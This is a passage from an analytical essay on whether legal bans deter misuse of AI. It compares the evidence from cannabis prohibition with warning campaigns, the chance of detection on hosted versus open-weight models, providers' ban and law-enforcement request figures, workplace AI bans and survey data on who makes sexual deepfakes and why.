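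### Police advertisements about cyberattacks

If premise 2 were true in its simplest form, telling people that an act is illegal should deter them about equally well for any offence. Police forces have tried this with DDoS attacks, which flood a website or game server with traffic from many computers until it stops working. The attackers are often young gamers, who can hire the service online. The police bought Google advertisements aimed at people searching for such services, and used some of them to tell people that the attacks are a crime under national law.

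*The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) compared attacks in six European countries that ran campaigns in 2021 and 2022 with attacks in six that did not. The results were mixed, and the campaigns did not clearly reduce attacks in the short term. An effect would have been hard to detect because many attacks come from abroad. In one set of records, only 48 per cent of attacks on Dutch targets originated in the Netherlands. Google also ended the Norwegian campaign early because it supposedly broke the company's advertising rules.

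An earlier British campaign looked more successful. The University of Cambridge's *Prevention better than cure* found that it may have halted the growth in attacks for seven or eight months, whereas arrests had only short-term effects. The later study covers more countries and campaigns, so it probably deserves more weight.

Experiments on hacking are no more encouraging. Moneva and Leukfeldt cite several in which researchers set up computers for intruders to break into and displayed a legal warning on some of them. The warnings did not reduce the number of break-ins, although in some experiments the intruders left sooner. Many of the intruders may have been automated programs, which no warning would deter.

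The response varies from one act to another, plausibly because some people's intentions are stronger than others'. A man who clicks on an advertisement while reading about bodybuilding has made no effort to commit the act, but someone who has broken into a computer, or gone looking for an attack to buy, has already decided to act. Timing may matter too, because some people see a police advertisement weeks before they would act.

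### From warnings to AI tools

Unlike a statute, a warning reaches people at the moment of the act and implies that someone is watching. People may have read about a statute months earlier or never have heard of it, just as many Americans did not know their own state's penalty for marijuana. The Australian results therefore probably overstate how much a bare prohibition on using an AI tool would deter people. A statute can also do things a warning cannot, such as closing down suppliers, but the trials provide no evidence about those effects.

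The results should carry over best to hosted models, because the provider can display a warning as soon as a user types a forbidden request, and the suggestion that someone may be watching would be true. A Japanese experiment gives some idea of what to expect. *Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users* (Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi, 2025) studied a chat app whose software identified users who seemed likely to break its rules against sexual grooming, or to become victims. A randomly chosen half received a message that said their behaviour resembled that of people who had got into trouble before and reminded them of the rules. Women who received it committed fewer violations for 12 weeks, but the effect on men was limited. That is discouraging for anyone hoping to repeat the Australian results, which came from men, although the message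 was mild and did not mention the law.

*When information security depends on font size* describes how users pay less attention to security warnings the more often they see them, and may ignore even a new warning if it resembles old ones. The Australian trials measured the response to a single warning, but someone who uses an AI system every day might see the same notice hundreds of times, often after an innocent request, and learn to click past it.

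When someone runs an open-weight model on a home computer, no provider can display the warning. The dark-web experiment is the nearest parallel, since users there also have good reason to think nobody can trace them. A search engine could still warn people while they are looking for the tool. In 2025, ISD, a research group that studies online harms, found that ordinary searches on Google, Yahoo and Bing led to tools for making sexual deepfakes within the first 20 results. *Think Twice Before You Search* (Rao and Thakur, 2025) examines how to design warnings for people searching for intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones. Such a warning would not reach anyone who already had the software or got a link from a friend.

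The participants and the content also limit the comparison. The Australian trials mostly involved men aged about 18 to 32, who gave up very little by turning back because they could easily find other lawful pornography. A person who wants a fake nude of a particular classmate has no easy substitute and, depending on the motive, may be more determined. The trials are even weaker evidence of how a company would decide whether to use a banned AI system, because several people may discuss the decision and take legal advice.

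No one knows where the people who turned back went next. Umbach and colleagues point out that a user who gives up after seeing Google's warning looks the same in the data as one who closes the page and opens a dark-web browser. In the first Australian trial, the illegality warning turned back about 25 more people in every 100. If half of those 25 found similar material on another site, the warning kept only 12 or 13 from viewing it. Displacement could be a larger problem for AI tools, because a user who sees a warning on one service can switch to another that has none, or download a model and see no more warnings.

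## The chance of being caught: cannabis users and AI misusers compared

Premise 3 requires AI bans to resemble cannabis laws, but the chance of being caught may differ greatly between them. Cannabis users in New South Wales were unlikely to be caught wherever they used the drug. For someone who misuses an AI model, the risk depends on where the model runs and what the person does with the result.

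### From the act to the penalty

The simplest model of deterrence multiplies one chance of punishment by one cost. Nagin points out that the chance of punishment is really a series of chances: that the police catch the offender, that prosecutors then bring charges, that a court convicts, and that it imposes a particular sentence. Each stage has its own cost to the offender. For a cannabis user in New South Wales, a version with two stages is enough:

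expected penalty = q × (C + r × J)

Here q is the chance of going to court in a given year, C is the cost of going to court, r is the chance that someone who goes to court is then sent to prison, and J is the cost of prison. In 1999, according to Weatherburn and Jones, 3,249 people came before the local courts solely for using or possessing cannabis, and 39 of them went to prison, so r was 1.2 per cent. Suppose a user would pay $1,000 to avoid court and $50,000 to avoid prison. With q at 1 in 280, the expected penalty is

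(1 ÷ 280) × ($1,000 + 0.012 × $50,000) = $5.71 a year.

If the police caught twice as many users, it would rise to $11.43. If the courts instead jailed twice as many of the people who came before them, it would rise only to $7.86. Catching more users has the larger effect because it makes every later stage more likely, while harsher sentencing changes only the last one.

### Evidence on certainty and severity

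Nagin's reading of the research is consistent with this arithmetic. He says that almost all the evidence that the certainty of punishment deters concerns the chance of being caught, and that it does not support making prison mandatory after an arrest.

Some of this evidence comes from sudden changes in policing. In September 1944, German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force. Robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, but fraud was less affected, presumably because fraudsters had never much feared officers on patrol. In a later randomised experiment, police roughly doubled their patrols at high-crime places, and calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 per cent. Misusing AI is more like fraud than robbery in this respect, so the evidence on patrols applies to it only if something else can make misusers expect to be caught, as patrols do for robbers.

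Studies of what people believe about their risk also point to the certainty of being caught as a deterrent. Tyler ranks it first, the speed of punishment second and its severity last. The College of Policing's *What stops people offending?* reports that Pratt and others combined 40 studies in 2009 and found that certainty deters the public whatever punishment follows. *Using risk of crime detection to study change in mechanisms* cites an earlier analysis that linked people's perceived risk of detection to their later involvement in crime, using data from a long-running study in Dunedin, New Zealand.

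The size of the effect is less clear. *Is Deterrence Effective?* (Dolling, Entorf and colleagues, 2009) examined 700 studies and found that the results depended partly on the research methods, which is a reason to distrust any single average. Still, *What Deters Crime?* describes a meta-analysis of 700 studies as evidence that legal penalties have some effect.

Local differences in punishment may also go unnoticed. *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* compares people's beliefs about punishment with actual levels in their counties. The rankings by belief and by actual level did not match for certainty, severity or speed. A government that raises the real chance of arrest therefore cannot count on people noticing.

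### The risk to a cannabis user

The figure of 1 in 280 is an estimate. Weatherburn and Jones assumed that 20 per cent of Australian adults used cannabis in 1999 and that a third of those users lived in New South Wales. If 18 per cent of adults used cannabis, the risk was about 1 in 250.

The figure also leaves out people who faced other charges alongside a cannabis charge. In 1999 the local courts dealt with 7,820 appearances that included a charge of using or possessing cannabis, about one for every 116 users. But nearly 60 per cent of these cases involved other offences too, and the police may have found the cannabis only because they were investigating something else.

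The risk accumulates over time. If it is the same every year, the chance that a user goes to court at least once in five years is

1 − (1 − 1/280)⁵ = 1.8 per cent.

A cannabis user's chance of being caught over 20 years is about 7 per cent. To reach the 30 per cent that Tyler mentions as a possible threshold for deterrence, a person would have to use cannabis for about a century. These are averages, and someone who smokes every day in a park runs a higher risk than someone who smokes at home twice a year.

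Police in the United States appear to have caught a larger share of users. Between 2002 and 2013, they made an average of 2.17 possession arrests a year for every 1,000 residents. About 11 per cent of people aged 12 and over used cannabis in a given year, so there was roughly one arrest a year for every 50 users. When a state's arrest rate rose by 1 per 1,000 residents, the share of people who thought possession carried no punishment fell by about 3 percentage points, and the share who thought it could lead to probation rose by a little under 1 point. The share who used cannabis fell by only 0.25 points, which could be due to chance.

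Even the largest plausible fall, about half a point, would be small given that arrests rose by nearly half. The comparison could miss some deterrence, because police may make more arrests when more people are using cannabis openly. It also provides little evidence about how likely people thought arrest was, because survey respondents were asked to name the maximum penalty, not to estimate the chance of arrest.

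An arrest can change how someone sees the risk of being caught, but perhaps not for long. *Recency and decay effects in sanction risk updating* (2026) notes that people tend to revise their estimates rationally after an arrest, and asks whether the change fades, as psychologists would expect. A man who has used cannabis for ten years and been arrested once might reasonably put his risk of arrest at 1 in 10 a year, which is 28 times the New South Wales figure for going to court. If he then goes several years without another arrest, he has good reason to lower his estimate.

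Other offenders carry on but take more care. *Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses*, a review of 34 studies, distinguishes between precautions that make punishment less likely and those that make it milder. A cannabis user might smoke only at home or carry a smaller amount. These precautions lower a risk that was already small, whereas a person who moves from a hosted AI model to a private one may remove most of a large risk in an afternoon.

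### What a provider can see

A cannabis user who smokes once a week and runs the average risk goes to court about once for every 14,600 times they smoke. The provider of a hosted model can check every request, and detection can be nearly certain and almost immediate for requests that its software reliably recognises.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million, nearly eight times as many, in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). These totals include breaches of ordinary terms and use of Claude from countries where the company does not offer it, so they do not measure dangerous use alone. One person may also lose many accounts. The increase could reflect more misuse, better detection, or more people signing up repeatedly.

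Even a perfect count of misusers who lost their accounts would not give the chance of being caught. That requires a second number:

chance of being caught = misusers caught ÷ all misusers.

Surveys give a rough estimate of how many people use cannabis, but nobody has a similar estimate of how many people misuse AI. If a company catches a million misusers and misses another million, the chance of being caught is 50 per cent, but if it misses nine million, the chance is 10 per cent. The number of bans it publishes would be the same in both cases.

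The companies' investigations of organised misuse show that a provider can see a group's internal paperwork at a stage when police investigating a drug ring rarely would. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also asked it to edit status reports, and from these OpenAI learned about a much larger effort to suppress dissent. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes members of an influence operation who had ChatGPT polish work reports that revealed how they tried to avoid exposure.

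Other kinds of misuse are harder to recognise. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia. A request for a friendly message to a lonely stranger may look innocent until someone connects it with hundreds of others. Another Cambodian ring had been using ChatGPT to support its schemes, but OpenAI began investigating it only after a lead from WhatsApp, according to the company's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

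Detailed investigations are also rare compared with bans. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company disrupted and reported just over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. A network may contain many accounts, but most users who break a provider's rules are probably never investigated by a person.

### From the provider to the police

A provider's detection of misuse is only the first step towards legal punishment. The provider must then tell the authorities, or the authorities must ask, and the police must act. The providers publish how often governments ask for data about users.

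| Government requests | Anthropic, July–December 2025 | OpenAI, July–December 2025 | OpenAI, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For account details, such as names | 20 | 224 | 620 |
| For content, such as prompts and replies | 2 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency requests | 0 | 10 | 28 |

The requests to Anthropic for account details or content covered at most 63 accounts, in a period when the company banned 1.45 million accounts. Anthropic handed over data in response to nine requests. Dividing 63 by 1.45 million would not give the risk of investigation, because a request may concern someone who never broke Anthropic's rules, and the company can also report users without a request. Still, the difference is so large that probably only a small share of bans lead to a police inquiry.

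OpenAI receives more requests, and the number is rising quickly. It received 309 in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to 209 of them. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 794 requests for the first half of 2026. Some of the increase may be due to police learning that chatbot conversations, like phone records, can be useful evidence in cases that have nothing to do with AI misuse. The companies count requests and disclosures, not arrests or convictions, so their figures provide no AI equivalent of the 1 in 280.

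Child sexual abuse material is the main exception, because providers report it routinely. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American organisation. OpenAI says that a report may identify the user responsible, and that NCMEC reviews reports and passes them to law enforcement. There are fewer users than reports, since several reports may concern the same person or image. Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content in the second half of 2025.

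A user of a hosted model who commits this offence therefore faces a real chance that the police will hear about it. How the police respond depends partly on their workload. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports from all sources in 2025, according to its publication *The Work Never Stops* (2026), and police forces cannot investigate millions of reports as thoroughly as a few thousand.

### Private use and what comes out of it

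When people run open-weight models on their own computers, there are no accounts to ban and no provider to answer police requests. The authorities would usually learn of such use only if the person shared the results, someone informed on them, or officers searched the computer for another reason. A person who already has the model files needs no supplier, whereas even someone who grows cannabis in a cupboard has to buy seeds and hide the smell.

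The average chance of detection therefore depends on how many people use each kind of model. Suppose that of 100 people who want to make fake nudes, 90 use a hosted service that catches half of them, and ten use a private model and are never caught. In total, 45 get caught. If 60 of the 90 switch to private models, only 15 get caught, although the service still catches half of those who misuse it. A provider that becomes stricter may lower the overall chance of detection if enough misusers leave.

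Private misuse of AI can become easier to detect than private use of cannabis once someone shares the resulting image. Smoking cannabis at home usually leaves no victim to complain, but a student who finds a fake nude of herself in a group chat has good reason to report it and may be able to guess who made it. If the maker keeps the image to himself or posts it anonymously on a foreign site, the victim may never find out who he is.

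The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes child abuse images, recorded more than 8,000 reports of AI-generated child abuse material in the first half of 2025, 14 per cent more than a year earlier, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse*. The CyberTipline takes reports from both the public and online services, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. But finding an image does not necessarily identify the person who made it. An open-weight model leaves no account to trace, so investigators may have to work from the place where someone posted the image.

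### Purchases and accounts

Opening an account or paying for a hosted service leaves a name, email address or payment record that can connect a user to an act discovered elsewhere, even if the user's prompts looked harmless. Most government requests to both companies were for account details of this kind. Cannabis users who pay a dealer in cash leave much less of a record.

The trail is weak if people can sign up under false names. In April 2026, Anthropic began testing identity checks. It said on a help page, copied in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026), that the checks were meant to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet its legal obligations. From 8 July, according to *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026), the company could ask personal users for photo ID and a selfie if it suspected them of abuse or of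 being under age. The checks do not apply to corporate customers or to developers who connect their own software to the model.

Identity checks could make account bans much harder to evade. Someone banned from an anonymous account can open another in minutes. If the provider has their passport on record, they have to borrow or forge an identity, or switch to a competitor with looser checks. Identity checks may also make threats of legal action more believable. But like other controls on hosted models, they give people who fear exposure another reason to leave.

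### Prevention without deterrence

Refusals and bans can stop misuse without deterring anyone. A threat of punishment works by raising the expected penalty, while a refusal works by denying the user what they wanted, such as a fake nude or malicious code. A refusal is therefore just as effective against people who don't fear punishment. But the person still wants the result, and has learned only that this model will not provide it.

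An account ban is closer to what criminologists call incapacitation, which prevents crimes by keeping the offender away from potential victims, as prison does. But the ban covers only one service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that people running such operations may use different models at different stages. When they do, no single provider can see the whole operation or stop it.

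The prospect of an account ban could deter some users. Suppose a man values his account at $20 and believes he has a 50 per cent chance of losing it if he makes a forbidden request. His expected penalty is $10, more than the cannabis user's $5.71 for a whole year, even though nobody will take him to court. But if he can replace the account for free, the expected penalty falls almost to zero. An account ban is also private, so it is far less likely than an arrest to damage his standing with family or employers.

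Nagin calls police officers "sentinels" when their presence deters people from committing a crime, leaving nobody to arrest. An AI provider could have the same effect if users believed it was watching and would report them. Warnings about tracing are meant to work the same way. The number of users banned does not measure this effect, because a deterred user never types the request. Nagin makes a similar objection to judging the police by arrests per reported crime.

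The difference between refusing a request and outlawing the act matters most when a person can switch from a hosted service to an open-weight model at home. The service's refusals have no effect there, but a belief that the act is illegal might still deter people, although they would have little reason to fear detection. The cannabis surveys are therefore a closer guide to private AI use than to hosted use, because most of the people they describe faced a very small risk of being caught, and some still cited the law. We can learn little from them about a system that blocks the act outright.

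### What monitoring costs in privacy

A provider has to examine permitted requests to detect forbidden ones. People use chatbots to discuss illness, money and sex, and some will say less if they think an employee or a police officer might read the conversation. Anthropic says it challenges government demands for data that are too broad, and tells users when their data is requested unless the law or an emergency prevents it. But *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* reports that, alongside its identity checks, the company replaced its requirement for a formal subpoena before sharing data with a "good faith belief" standard, which allows it to disclose conversations without a court order.

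Another drawback of detection is false alarms, which can outnumber correct detections when misuse is rare. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is forbidden, and a detector catches 99 per cent of forbidden requests but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent ones. Out of 10 million requests, it correctly flags 990 and wrongly flags 9,999, so about nine in ten flags are mistakes. A provider needs much stronger evidence to report a user to the police than to refuse a request, because a mistaken report can do serious harm, while a mistaken refusal may waste a few minutes.

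Anthropic's appeal figures only roughly indicate how often it bans people wrongly. Users filed about 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025, and the company overturned about 1,700 bans, which is 3 per cent of appeals and about 0.1 per cent of all bans. The true error rate could be higher, because many wrongly banned people may not appeal and the company itself decides the appeals.

Catching misusers of open-weight models as reliably would require far greater intrusion on privacy. A government would have to inspect what people run on their own computers, just as it would have to search a great many homes to catch most cannabis users.

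## Motives: workers who ignore AI rules, makers of sexual deepfakes and determined offenders

Premise 3 also requires people who break AI bans to have motives like those of cannabis users. Most people use cannabis for private pleasure, but the motives for misusing AI vary much more. An office worker wants to finish a report sooner, a young man wants to amuse his friends, and a few people want to do serious harm. A ban that stops the office worker may have no effect on people who want to do serious harm.

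The simple model of deterrence, with one term added, explains why. A person breaks a ban if

G > p × S + M

Here G is what the person gains from the act, after subtracting every reason against it except the law. As before, p × S is the expected penalty. M is how much the person dislikes breaking a rule, whatever the chance of punishment. The ban changes the behaviour only of people whose G is positive but small, because those with G below zero would not do it even if it were legal, and those with very high G do it despite the ban.

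Suppose 100 people would do something if it were legal, and each considers the risk and discomfort of breaking the law as bad as losing $10. If their gains from doing it are spread evenly between $0 and $100, a ban stops 10 of them. If 60 of them gain less than $10, it stops 60. If they all gain more than $50, it stops nobody, and it would still stop nobody if the risk and discomfort were as bad as losing $20. Two bans with the same penalty and the same chance of detection can therefore have very different effects.

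### Workers whose employers ban AI

Several surveys seem to show that many workers would keep using AI despite a ban, even though most people who use it at work do so because it is convenient. The accounting firm EisnerAmper asked 1,017 American desk workers, all of whom had a degree and had worked with AI in the past year, what they would do if their organisation banned AI. According to Accounting Today's *People say they'd use AI even if it was banned*, 28 per cent said they would keep using it, and another 14.5 per cent said they might.

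About 57 per cent of these users did not say that they would or might carry on, although the headline emphasises defiance. If all of that 57 per cent stopped, the ban would cut the number of users by more than half. By Jacobi and Sovinsky's figures, Australia's cannabis ban kept only about a third of potential users from using the drug.

Other surveys found similar or greater defiance. TechRadar's *Shadow AI isn't going anywhere, so businesses should just give in* reports a survey by the software company Software AG, in which three quarters of workers used AI and 46 per cent said they would refuse to give up their AI tools if their organisation banned them. If the 46 per cent is a share of everyone surveyed, about six in ten users would defy a ban. Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* reports a survey by the technology firm TrustedTech, in which nearly a third of employees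 said they would keep using AI even if the rules prohibited it and they could face discipline.

Cannabis researchers asked people living under a ban what they would do without it, whereas these firms asked people who mostly had no ban what they would do under one. Both kinds of answer are stated intentions, but they may err in different ways. Workers risk nothing by telling a survey company that they would defy their boss, and some may say so simply because they like the tool. They may also be imagining a ban that nobody enforces. Only 22 per cent of EisnerAmper's respondents said their organisation monitored AI use, and 11 per cent said it blocked ChatGPT and other public models, but an employer that banned AI might start doing both.

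The sponsors also have an interest in the results. They sell software or advice to employers, and a finding that bans fail may persuade employers to buy approved tools or pay for help with a policy. The figures may still be right, but the sponsors' interest is a reason to look for other evidence.

Breaking an employer's rule is also not a crime, so a person who would never break the law might ignore the rule without much guilt. That would make M smaller than for a legal ban. The penalty can still be severe, because a worker can lose her job. A workplace ban could therefore be more effective than a criminal law if the employer checked for violations, and less effective if it did not.

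### What workers actually do

In some surveys, people report what they have done instead of what they intend to do. The software company PagerDuty found that 66 per cent of office professionals had used AI for work while believing they were not allowed to, according to TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'*. The figure was 72 per cent in organisations with at least 1,500 employees and 60 per cent in smaller ones.

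Among workers whose employers caught them breaking AI policies, 48 per cent faced formal discipline and more than half received informal guidance. The survey does not give the chance of being caught, so the expected penalty could still be tiny.

Many workers also doubted that the rules were fair or sensible. About 81 per cent believed their leaders followed different standards, and 72 per cent thought they understood how to use AI in their job better than the people who managed AI policy. If Tyler is right that people obey more readily when they think an authority makes and applies its rules fairly, these workers had little reason to obey except fear of getting caught. Their suspicion of their leaders seems to have had some basis, since 65 per cent of decision-makers in TrustedTech's survey used unapproved AI tools, compared with 31 per cent of other employees.

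Decision-makers were also more likely to believe that their organisation monitored AI use, which is the opposite of what we would expect if monitoring deterred people. Perhaps they gain more from the tools, or expect milder treatment if caught. Help Net Security suggests that some may avoid the approved tools because they don't want a record of their activity. In that case, monitoring moved them to other tools without reducing their use of AI.

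The 66 per cent figure is weaker evidence against bans than it looks. It counts someone who broke a rule once the same as someone who breaks it every day. Many policies allow one AI tool and forbid others, so some of these workers may have had a permitted tool but preferred another. The figure also leaves out the people the rule deterred, as figures for cannabis use under prohibition do.

Independent research from Denmark allows a rough comparison between workplaces with different rules. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots are likely to affect, such as teaching, law and software development. The national statistics office sent the invitations. About 43 per cent of employers encouraged workers to use chatbots, 21 per cent allowed it and only 6 per cent prohibited it.

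Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41 per cent of workers had used one at work and 7 per cent did so daily. Where employers encouraged their use but provided no special tools or training, the figures were 76 per cent and 18 per cent. In an earlier analysis of the same survey, use in workplaces that prohibited chatbots was roughly a third of the baseline rate. That would mean about 15 per cent of workers in those workplaces had used one despite the ban.

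So the employer's attitude seems to matter a great deal in both directions, as we would expect if many workers were nearly indifferent. The reduction under a ban is also close to what EisnerAmper's respondents predicted, since 28 to 43 per cent of them said they would or might carry on.

The Danish figures do not prove that the bans caused the difference. Humlum and Vestergaard call their comparisons of employer policies descriptive. They compare workers in the same occupation, but an employer that bans chatbots may handle more sensitive data than its competitors, and its staff may already be more cautious. Workers may also conceal forbidden use from an official survey. The few remaining bans are in jobs such as financial advice, where confidentiality matters, and law, where mistakes have serious consequences. Chatbots have also become far more useful since 2024. As G rises, fewer workers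 remain near indifference, and the same ban will stop a smaller share of them.

A fall in reported use may also hide a change in where people use AI. PagerDuty found that some workers use AI on their own devices to avoid leaving a trace, and 43 per cent of its respondents admitted entering emails or other work data into public AI systems. An employer that bans AI to protect its data might reduce the number of users but know less about what the remaining ones do.

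### How many people make sexual deepfakes, and why

A sexual deepfake is a fake sexual image or video of a real person, usually made with AI and without that person's consent. Unlike cannabis use or a hastily drafted report, it has a direct victim. Most people would not make one even if it were legal, because they think it is wrong. Those who do make them differ widely in how much they want to.

The largest survey is by Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*. In May and June 2023, the polling company YouGov surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries. Of these, 1.8 per cent admitted to creating, sharing or threatening to share a sexual deepfake of someone. About 1.0 per cent had created one, 1.0 per cent had threatened to share one and 0.7 per cent had shared one.

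The overall figure is weighted by population, so it depends heavily on the United States, which had the highest rate. A simple average of the ten countries would be 1.1 per cent. The overall figure also covers only videos, because the survey asked about deepfakes only when people said the image they had altered was a video. It leaves out most of what nudification systems produce.

A later survey by Rebecca Umbach and several others included still images. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 3.2 per cent of 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States admitted to creating, sharing or threatening to share AI-generated sexual images of someone without consent. The rate was 6.1 per cent in the United Kingdom, 3.5 per cent in Australia and 2.6 per cent in the United States. The two surveys covered different countries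 and counted different things, so comparing them doesn't show that offending nearly doubled after 2023.

Such small percentages are also easy to distort. If one person in 100 wrongly ticks "yes", through carelessness or as a joke, those answers could account for more than half of a 1.8 per cent rate. Other people will hide what they did, particularly if they know it is a crime.

People who admitted creating deepfakes most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or show off. Those who shared them most often said they did it for fun or as a joke. But 22 per cent of creators and 26 per cent of sharers said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation, and 12 per cent of creators and 20 per cent of sharers said they did it for money. The targets were most often current or former sexual partners.

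If these answers are accurate, many offenders had a fairly weak motive. A man who makes a fake nude because he wonders whether the software works could satisfy his curiosity in some other way. He may care so little about making the image that a ban would stop him, if he knew about it. A man who wants to ruin his former girlfriend's career is much harder to deter. Viewing deepfakes is far more common than making them, and seems to involve weak motives too. About 18 per cent of the adults surveyed had deliberately viewed one, most often out of curiosity.

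But offenders' stated motives are no more reliable than abstainers' stated reasons. "It was a joke" is easier to admit than "I wanted to humiliate her", and the same person may have had both motives.

Interviews with offenders show how the motives can overlap. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews conducted in June 2024 with ten Australians who had made sexual deepfakes and 15 victims. A recruitment company found the participants, so they are not a representative sample. The offenders were eight men and two women, aged 22 to 53, and all had shared what they made.

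Some described their curiosity and their surprise at how easy it was, and several wanted to impress male friends. One said his friends admired his skill, and none of them told him not to send the image. Two wanted revenge after a relationship ended. One said he was not normally a person who would hurt anybody, but had felt out of control with anger. He could easily not have thought about prosecution at that point. The other feared exposure, but instead of stopping, he avoided pictures that someone could trace to him.

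None of the ten had faced any legal penalty, and only one said his victim had threatened to go to the police. Three victims tried to report what had happened, but the police took no action. They advised one victim to delete the photo and told another to change her phone number.

These interviews show that some people with quite weak motives went ahead, and that they had little reason to expect punishment. The interviews can't show whether the law deterred others, because people it had stopped were not eligible to take part.

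### Whether continued offending shows that laws fail

Umbach and colleagues point out that people in countries with specific laws against sexual deepfakes still reported making them, and take this as a sign that the laws are inadequate to deter offenders. Their results by country follow.

| Country | Specific law in mid-2023 | Admitted offending (margin of error) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | In four states | 2.6% (1.8–3.5) |
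| Australia | In some states and territories | 2.4% (1.6–3.3) |
| South Korea | Yes | 1.2% (0.7–1.8) |
| Mexico | No | 1.2% (0.8–1.8) |
| France | No | 1.1% (0.7–1.8) |
| Spain | No | 0.8% (0.4–1.3) |
| Denmark | No | 0.7% (0.4–1.2) |
| Poland | No | 0.5% (0.3–1.0) |
| Netherlands | No | 0.4% (0.1–0.7) |
| Belgium | No | 0.3% (0.1–0.7) |

The average was about 2.1 per cent in the three countries with at least some law and 0.7 per cent in the other seven. It is far more likely that the countries differ in other ways, or that legislators acted first where the problem was already serious, than that banning deepfakes triples the number of people who make them. The fact that some people break a law is even weaker evidence of its effect, since every law has violators.

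The survey's questions also make it unsuitable for testing deterrence. They covered everything a person had done since turning 18. Sexual deepfakes first appeared in late 2017, so an Australian who made one in 2018, before his state banned it, counts the same as someone who made one after the ban. The Australian laws also covered distributing these images, whereas the survey counted people who made one but never shared it. Some of the people in the table may therefore have broken no law.

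Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers argue more convincingly that a law can deter only if people know about it and the authorities prosecute some of those who break it. Only 28 per cent of respondents knew even a little about deepfake pornography, and probably fewer knew the law on it. Very few people had been prosecuted anywhere. This evidence suggests that the laws of 2023 probably deterred few people, but that may be because they were rarely enforced or publicised. The survey cannot show how much a well-known law with regular prosecutions would deter people.

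Later laws don't make countries any easier to compare. Eaton, Scott and colleagues wrote in *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations* (2025) that the United States had not criminalised the creation of sexual deepfakes, while the United Kingdom was in the process of criminalising it. Yet in the survey of 7,231 adults, the American rate was the lowest of the three and the British the highest. This comparison has the same weakness as the table, which limits its use as further evidence that criminal law fails.

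### Whether the law changes what people think of deepfakes

A law might reduce offending by changing how people see the act, even if it frightens nobody. Flynn and colleagues argue that the law sends a strong message that society does not tolerate harmful behaviour, and they favour criminalising the creation and possession of such images as well as threats to make or share them. Umbach and colleagues have doubts about deterrence but accept that legislation helps to create norms.

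The interviews suggest how this might work. Offenders played down the harm by calling the images a joke or art, or by blaming the victim for having put pictures of herself online. Asher Flynn, who led the interview study, says in Monash University's *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse* that such excuses make the abuse harder to recognise and report, which weakens any deterrent effect. If everyone knew that making a sexual deepfake was a crime, the excuses might sound less convincing. It would also be easier for a friend who felt uneasy about an image in a group chat to object, because he could say that it was illegal instead of having to argue that it was disrespectful to women.

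Leaving deepfakes out of a law can also suggest that they are less serious. Before England and Wales changed their law in 2023, one justification for not covering deepfakes was that a fake image did less harm than a real one, which is an excuse offenders also make.

Evidence that a law has changed anyone's opinion is harder to find. Eaton and colleagues showed 1,925 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia computer-generated nude images, and asked them to judge the victim and the perpetrator as if the images were sexual deepfakes. Americans blamed the victim more than the British and Australians did, held the perpetrator less responsible and saw less harm. That fits the idea that stricter laws go with stricter attitudes. But the experiment randomly varied the victim's race and gender, not the law, so Americans may differ for other reasons. A public that already disapproves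 of deepfakes is also more likely to demand a law against them.

The ten-country survey points slightly the other way. Respondents rated their agreement that nobody should get upset if someone makes a fake sexual video of them, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Australia, South Korea and the United States, the three countries with some law, all averaged 1.8. The seven countries without one averaged between 1.4 and 1.7. These small differences don't show that laws make people tolerant, just as the table doesn't show that laws increase offending. But the low averages suggest that most people condemned deepfakes strongly even without a law, so a ban could have done little to change the majority's opinion.

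The law's signal might have more effect on the minority who offend, or on opinions about viewing deepfakes. Respondents in every country considered viewing a deepfake less deserving of punishment than making or sharing one. People are probably more open to a signal from the law when they have not yet made up their minds.

### South Korea as a possible test

South Korea offers a better chance to study the effect of a law because it tightened its rules in 2024. Eaton and colleagues list it among the countries that have made creating sexual deepfakes a crime. Its laws were already strict by international standards. According to Umbach and colleagues, a person could go to prison for up to three years just for viewing intimate images shared without consent.

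Their survey gives a baseline from 2023, the year before the change. In it, 1.2 per cent of South Korean adults admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share a deepfake video, and 3.1 per cent said they had been victims, one of the highest rates in the survey. Among those who added a comment, 55 per cent called for stronger laws. Many wanted severe punishment, which suggests they did not think the existing law was working.

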